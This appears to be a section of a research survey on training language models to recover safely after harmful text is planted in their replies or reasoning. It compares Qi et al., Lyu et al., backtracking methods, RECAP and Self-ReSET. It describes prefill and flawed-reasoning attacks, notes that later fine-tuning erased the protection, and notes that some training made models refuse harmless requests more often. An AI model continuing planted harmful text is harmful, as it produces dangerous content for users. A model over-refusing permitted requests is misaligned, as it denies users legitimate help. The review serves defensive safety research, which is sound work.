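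## Fixes that teach recovery from planted unsafe text

A model that rarely lapses during training gets little practice at recovering. Researchers can provide that practice by starting a reply with unsafe text and training the model to continue safely. This training makes models much better at recovering from planted text, and in some tests it also made them safer when no text was planted. The main results concern harmful requests rather than accuracy, but none come from long conversations.

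### Refusals in the middle of a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues introduced a simple version in 2024. Each of their examples combined a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to write the refusal straight after the harmful text. To preserve its ordinary behaviour, they also trained it on harmless requests x′, using replies y′ that it had written before this training. The training minimised

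0.2 × E[−log p(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] + 0.8 × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where E is the average over examples. Half the time k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

This fix used only 256 harmful requests, but it cut the rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% after five planted tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40. It also helped when no text was planted. In the test that searched for token-picking settings that would make the model fail, the rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

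The protection fades as the unsafe text gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that models with this training refused about 40% of the time on average after 500 unsafe tokens. Gemma 2 9B refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of questions, up from almost never before the training. The longest unsafe passages in Qi and colleagues' training recipe had 100 tokens, so the models had learned to recover from longer passages than they were trained on, but not reliably.

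This may matter less in ordinary use, because a model that usually recovers early would seldom write 500 unsafe tokens. If it had a 90% chance of recovering in each 100 tokens, only one lapse in 100,000 would last that long. But the lapses that continue are likely to be the ones the model is worst at recognising, so the real share could be much higher.

A more practical weakness is that later training can erase the protection. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the retrained Gemma on harmless instructions, and after 50 training steps its refusal rate following 100 unsafe tokens had fallen from 90% to 10%. Developers often fine-tune models this way to adapt them to new uses.

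### Searching for the hardest place to recover

Qi and colleagues always put the unsafe text at the start of the reply, but a model could lapse anywhere. Lyu and colleagues, who argue that ordinary refusals teach a model little after their opening words, therefore placed unsafe text inside refusals and trained on the position where recovery looked hardest:

min over θ of E[−log p_θ(r | τ*)], where τ* is the τ in A with the largest Φ_θ(τ)

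Here θ stands for the model's parameters, r is the full refusal, and A is a set of partly written replies to the same harmful request. The score Φ measures how strongly the model favours continuing the harmful answer over refusing. Each update works as follows:

1. The software cuts a refusal at 32 random positions and adds the same 50 tokens of unsafe text at each cut.
2. For each of the 32 partial replies, it calculates Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ). H is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next part of the harmful answer. R is the highest average log-probability it gives to any of four short refusal openings.
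3. It selects the partial reply with the highest score and trains the model to write the refusal from there.

Suppose that at one position the average probabilities are 60% for the harmful continuation and 5% for the best refusal opening, and at another they are 50% and 20%. The first position scores log(60/5), about 2.5, and the second scores log(50/20), about 0.9, so the software picks the first. It repeats the search as the model changes, so training targets the model's current weak points.

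Lyu and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training and with a version of Qi and colleagues' method that always planted 50 tokens at the start. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to write a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens.

| Training | 25 unsafe tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
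| Recovery at the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery at the hardest position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The two kinds of recovery training did about equally well when the unsafe text came first, but their results differed widely when it came later. The pattern was much the same in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B, training on the hardest position again did much better when the unsafe text came inside a refusal (6.6% against 24.8% after 100 tokens), but somewhat worse when it came at the start (29.2% against 22.6%).

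What the models learned therefore depended partly on where they had practised. Models trained on Tsui's examples of corrected mistakes learned a habit that carried over to other subjects, but training to recover at the start of a reply carried over only partly to later positions.

Whether searching for the hardest position helped is less clear, because Lyu and colleagues did not test training at random positions, which might have worked as well. The low failure rates inside refusals may also have a simpler explanation. The reply already contains the beginning of the refusal that the model is learning to write, so the model could learn to copy it. When the unsafe text comes first, there is no refusal to copy. Lyu and colleagues present the method as a first step.

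### Returning to a helpful answer

In a long output, unsafe text may well appear partway through a reasonable answer instead of a refusal. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) taught models to produce a special reset token after unsafe text and then restart the whole reply. This is wasteful if one bad sentence follows pages of useful work, because the restart discards those pages too.

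Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, used a more selective command. They took safe answers that the model had written, inserted a harmful passage into each, and trained the model to say how many tokens to delete and then carry on with the original answer. The software removes the deleted passage from what the user sees, though the model can still read it. A second stage used reinforcement learning on the model's own replies, with another model as the judge:

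| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe reply without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes unsafe text and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes unsafe text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was safe | −0.5 |
| Leaves unsafe text in place | −1 |

On a test with harmful text planted in the middle of a reply, five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models failed 61% to 72% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning. After training on planted passages, they failed 3% to 6% of the time. A second stage of training, on the model's own lapses, left the failure rate almost unchanged at 3% to 7%. The test contained only planted lapses, so the second stage may still help with the model's own.

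### Planting flawed reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues designed RECAP, the best-tested method of this kind, for models that reason before they answer (*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, 2026). They first showed that such models readily follow another model's reasoning. When four models had to continue from the first 200 words of reasoning written by the least safe model in their family, their average rate of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. When the four models other than the safest continued from the safest model's reasoning, their average rose from 44% to 64%.

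RECAP uses reinforcement learning on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, it plants up to 500 words of flawed reasoning from another model. The planted reasoning favours complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model being trained continues from there, and its reward depends only on the final answer. Training changes the probabilities of the model's own tokens, not the planted ones.

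The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and the training compares their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − average reward) / standard deviation

If four attempts recover and earn 1 while twelve fail and earn 0, A is 1.73 for the recoveries and −0.58 for the failures. Training then makes the recoveries more likely. If every attempt fails, the software discards the prompt, so RECAP can strengthen recovery only where the model already has some chance of recovering.

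Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning, the same training without planted reasoning. Each cell gives the result before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning and after RECAP.

| Test | Llama-based model, 8 billion parameters | Qwen-based model, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to direct harmful requests | 57.8%, 96.8%, 99.7% | 68.7%, 99.0%, 99.0% |
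| Safe answers after planted reasoning | 45.1%, 79.2%, 98.7% | 49.2%, 80.5%, 98.1% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks | 24.4%, 72.9%, 88.8% | 34.4%, 77.6%, 91.7% |
| Helpful answers to harmless but alarming requests | 90.4%, 78.0%, 91.9% | 96.0%, 96.8%, 96.8% |
| Right answers to maths problems | 81.0%, 82.2%, 83.6% | 86.4%, 88.8%, 90.0% |

The jailbreak results are the most relevant to natural lapses, because the models wrote all of their own reasoning in that test. RECAP raised the rate of safe answers by 14 to 16 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. It also made the 8-billion-parameter model more willing to help with harmless requests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model refuse them more often. Human raters who checked 250 answers judged 92.8% safe after RECAP and 82.0% safe after ordinary reinforcement learning, close to the automated judges' figures.

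The planted reasoning seems to need flaws for the training to work. When Peng and colleagues planted safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no planting, presumably because it could earn the reward by following the planted text. When every harmful request came with flawed reasoning, the model did not learn to begin safely by itself, and it was less safe than when an intermediate share of requests did. Planted passages of 700 words also worked less well than passages of 500.

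The gains persisted over repeated tests. Each time the 8-billion-parameter model finished, the researchers told it to start again and planted the same flawed reasoning. Its rate of safe answers fell only from 98.7% in the first round to 97.4% in the third, while the rate for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 79.2% to 69.7%. However, each earlier correction stayed in the context, which may have helped the model repeat it. Three rounds on one request are also far shorter than a long conversation.

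### Planted lapses compared with the model's own

On-policy training covers the states a model reaches by itself, but it yields fewer lapses to train on as the model improves. Researchers can plant as many lapses as they want, at any length, but these may not resemble the ones the model would produce. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed collection of lapses covers only a small part of a model's possible failures, and that those failures change during training.

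Their method combines the two approaches. During reinforcement learning, a separate safety model monitors the reasoning and finds the point where it becomes unsafe. The software stores the text up to that point, discarding the oldest examples as it adds new ones. Later, the model continues from the stored text and is rewarded for a safe final answer. They report that models trained this way recovered from unsafe reasoning better than models trained with the baselines, which included RECAP.

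Storing lapses lets a model train on a rare one more than once, but it can't supply lapses the model never produces. The method also cuts the text at the first sign of danger, so it gives little direct training in recovering from a long lapse.

The source of the planted text may matter less than the source of the correction. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RECAP worked almost equally well whether a Qwen-based or a Llama model had written the flawed reasoning. In both cases the Qwen3 model wrote the recovery itself, so RECAP is on-policy after the planted passage. Qi et al. and Lyu et al. instead trained models to reproduce fixed refusals.

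Training a model on fixed answers written by other models can make its responses worse. When Sel and colleagues used an earlier method that relies on such answers, a judge preferred the retrained model to the standard one only 28.2% of the time. When the model wrote the answers itself, the figure was 49.4%, or nearly even. The other models' answers were also more generic, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, likewise had each model write its own training replies, because replies from other models often differ in tone and structure.

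Recovery training can also make a model worse at harmless tasks. A long answer has to stay consistent with what came before, but these examples reward the model for breaking off. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their examples, in which a refusal abruptly follows a harmful passage, are not coherent text. Each method therefore needs a way to keep the model from breaking off harmless answers, such as harmless examples, overcautious reasoning for the model to overcome, or Sel and colleagues' penalty for deleting safe text.

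RECAP shows that a model can learn to recover from planted unsafe text without losing ability or helpfulness, at least on short tasks. In the on-policy tests by Fu and colleagues, every model refused more harmless requests after training. But the two studies used different models, data and training goals, so this doesn't show that planting is better. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning gave better safety and reasoning than fine-tuning on fixed safety examples, which suggests that how the model learns may matter as much as whether the lapses are planted or the model's own.

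### What a cure would say about the cause

Even if recovery training stopped safety drift, that would not show that the model's own lapses had caused the drift, because all four views predict some benefit. The training gives the model practice it lacked, extends refusals beyond the opening words, and teaches it that a careful speaker can make a mistake and correct it. Even if persistent users caused every first lapse, a model that recovered quickly would write less unsafe text. A fix can also work without removing the apparent cause, as when Yong and Bach's 50 safety examples restored refusals in a model that still often made excuses.

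An overall safety score also can't show whether a model recovers better or lapses less often in the first place, since either can reduce the unsafe share of a long output. RECAP may have improved both. On the jailbreak test, its models questioned their own reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the training could also have made them more cautious from the start.

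A failure could be more informative. If a model recovered from almost every planted lapse but its safety still declined as much in long conversations, then either poor recovery was not the main cause or the practice did not carry over to natural lapses. The second explanation is plausible because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models react differently to their own writing than to other models' writing. But 69% of the first self-corrections by RECAP's models came after the first quarter of the reasoning they wrote themselves, so they don't seem to react only to the point where the planted text ends and their own begins.

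Researchers could test this by collecting natural lapses from the original model, as *Self-ReSET* does, and matching them with planted ones. They could then measure how well the model recovers from each kind before and after training. They could also ask the model whether it wrote each passage, as *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* does. If recovery improved only for passages the model identified as someone else's, the training would have taught it to reject text from other sources without changing how it responds to its own lapses.
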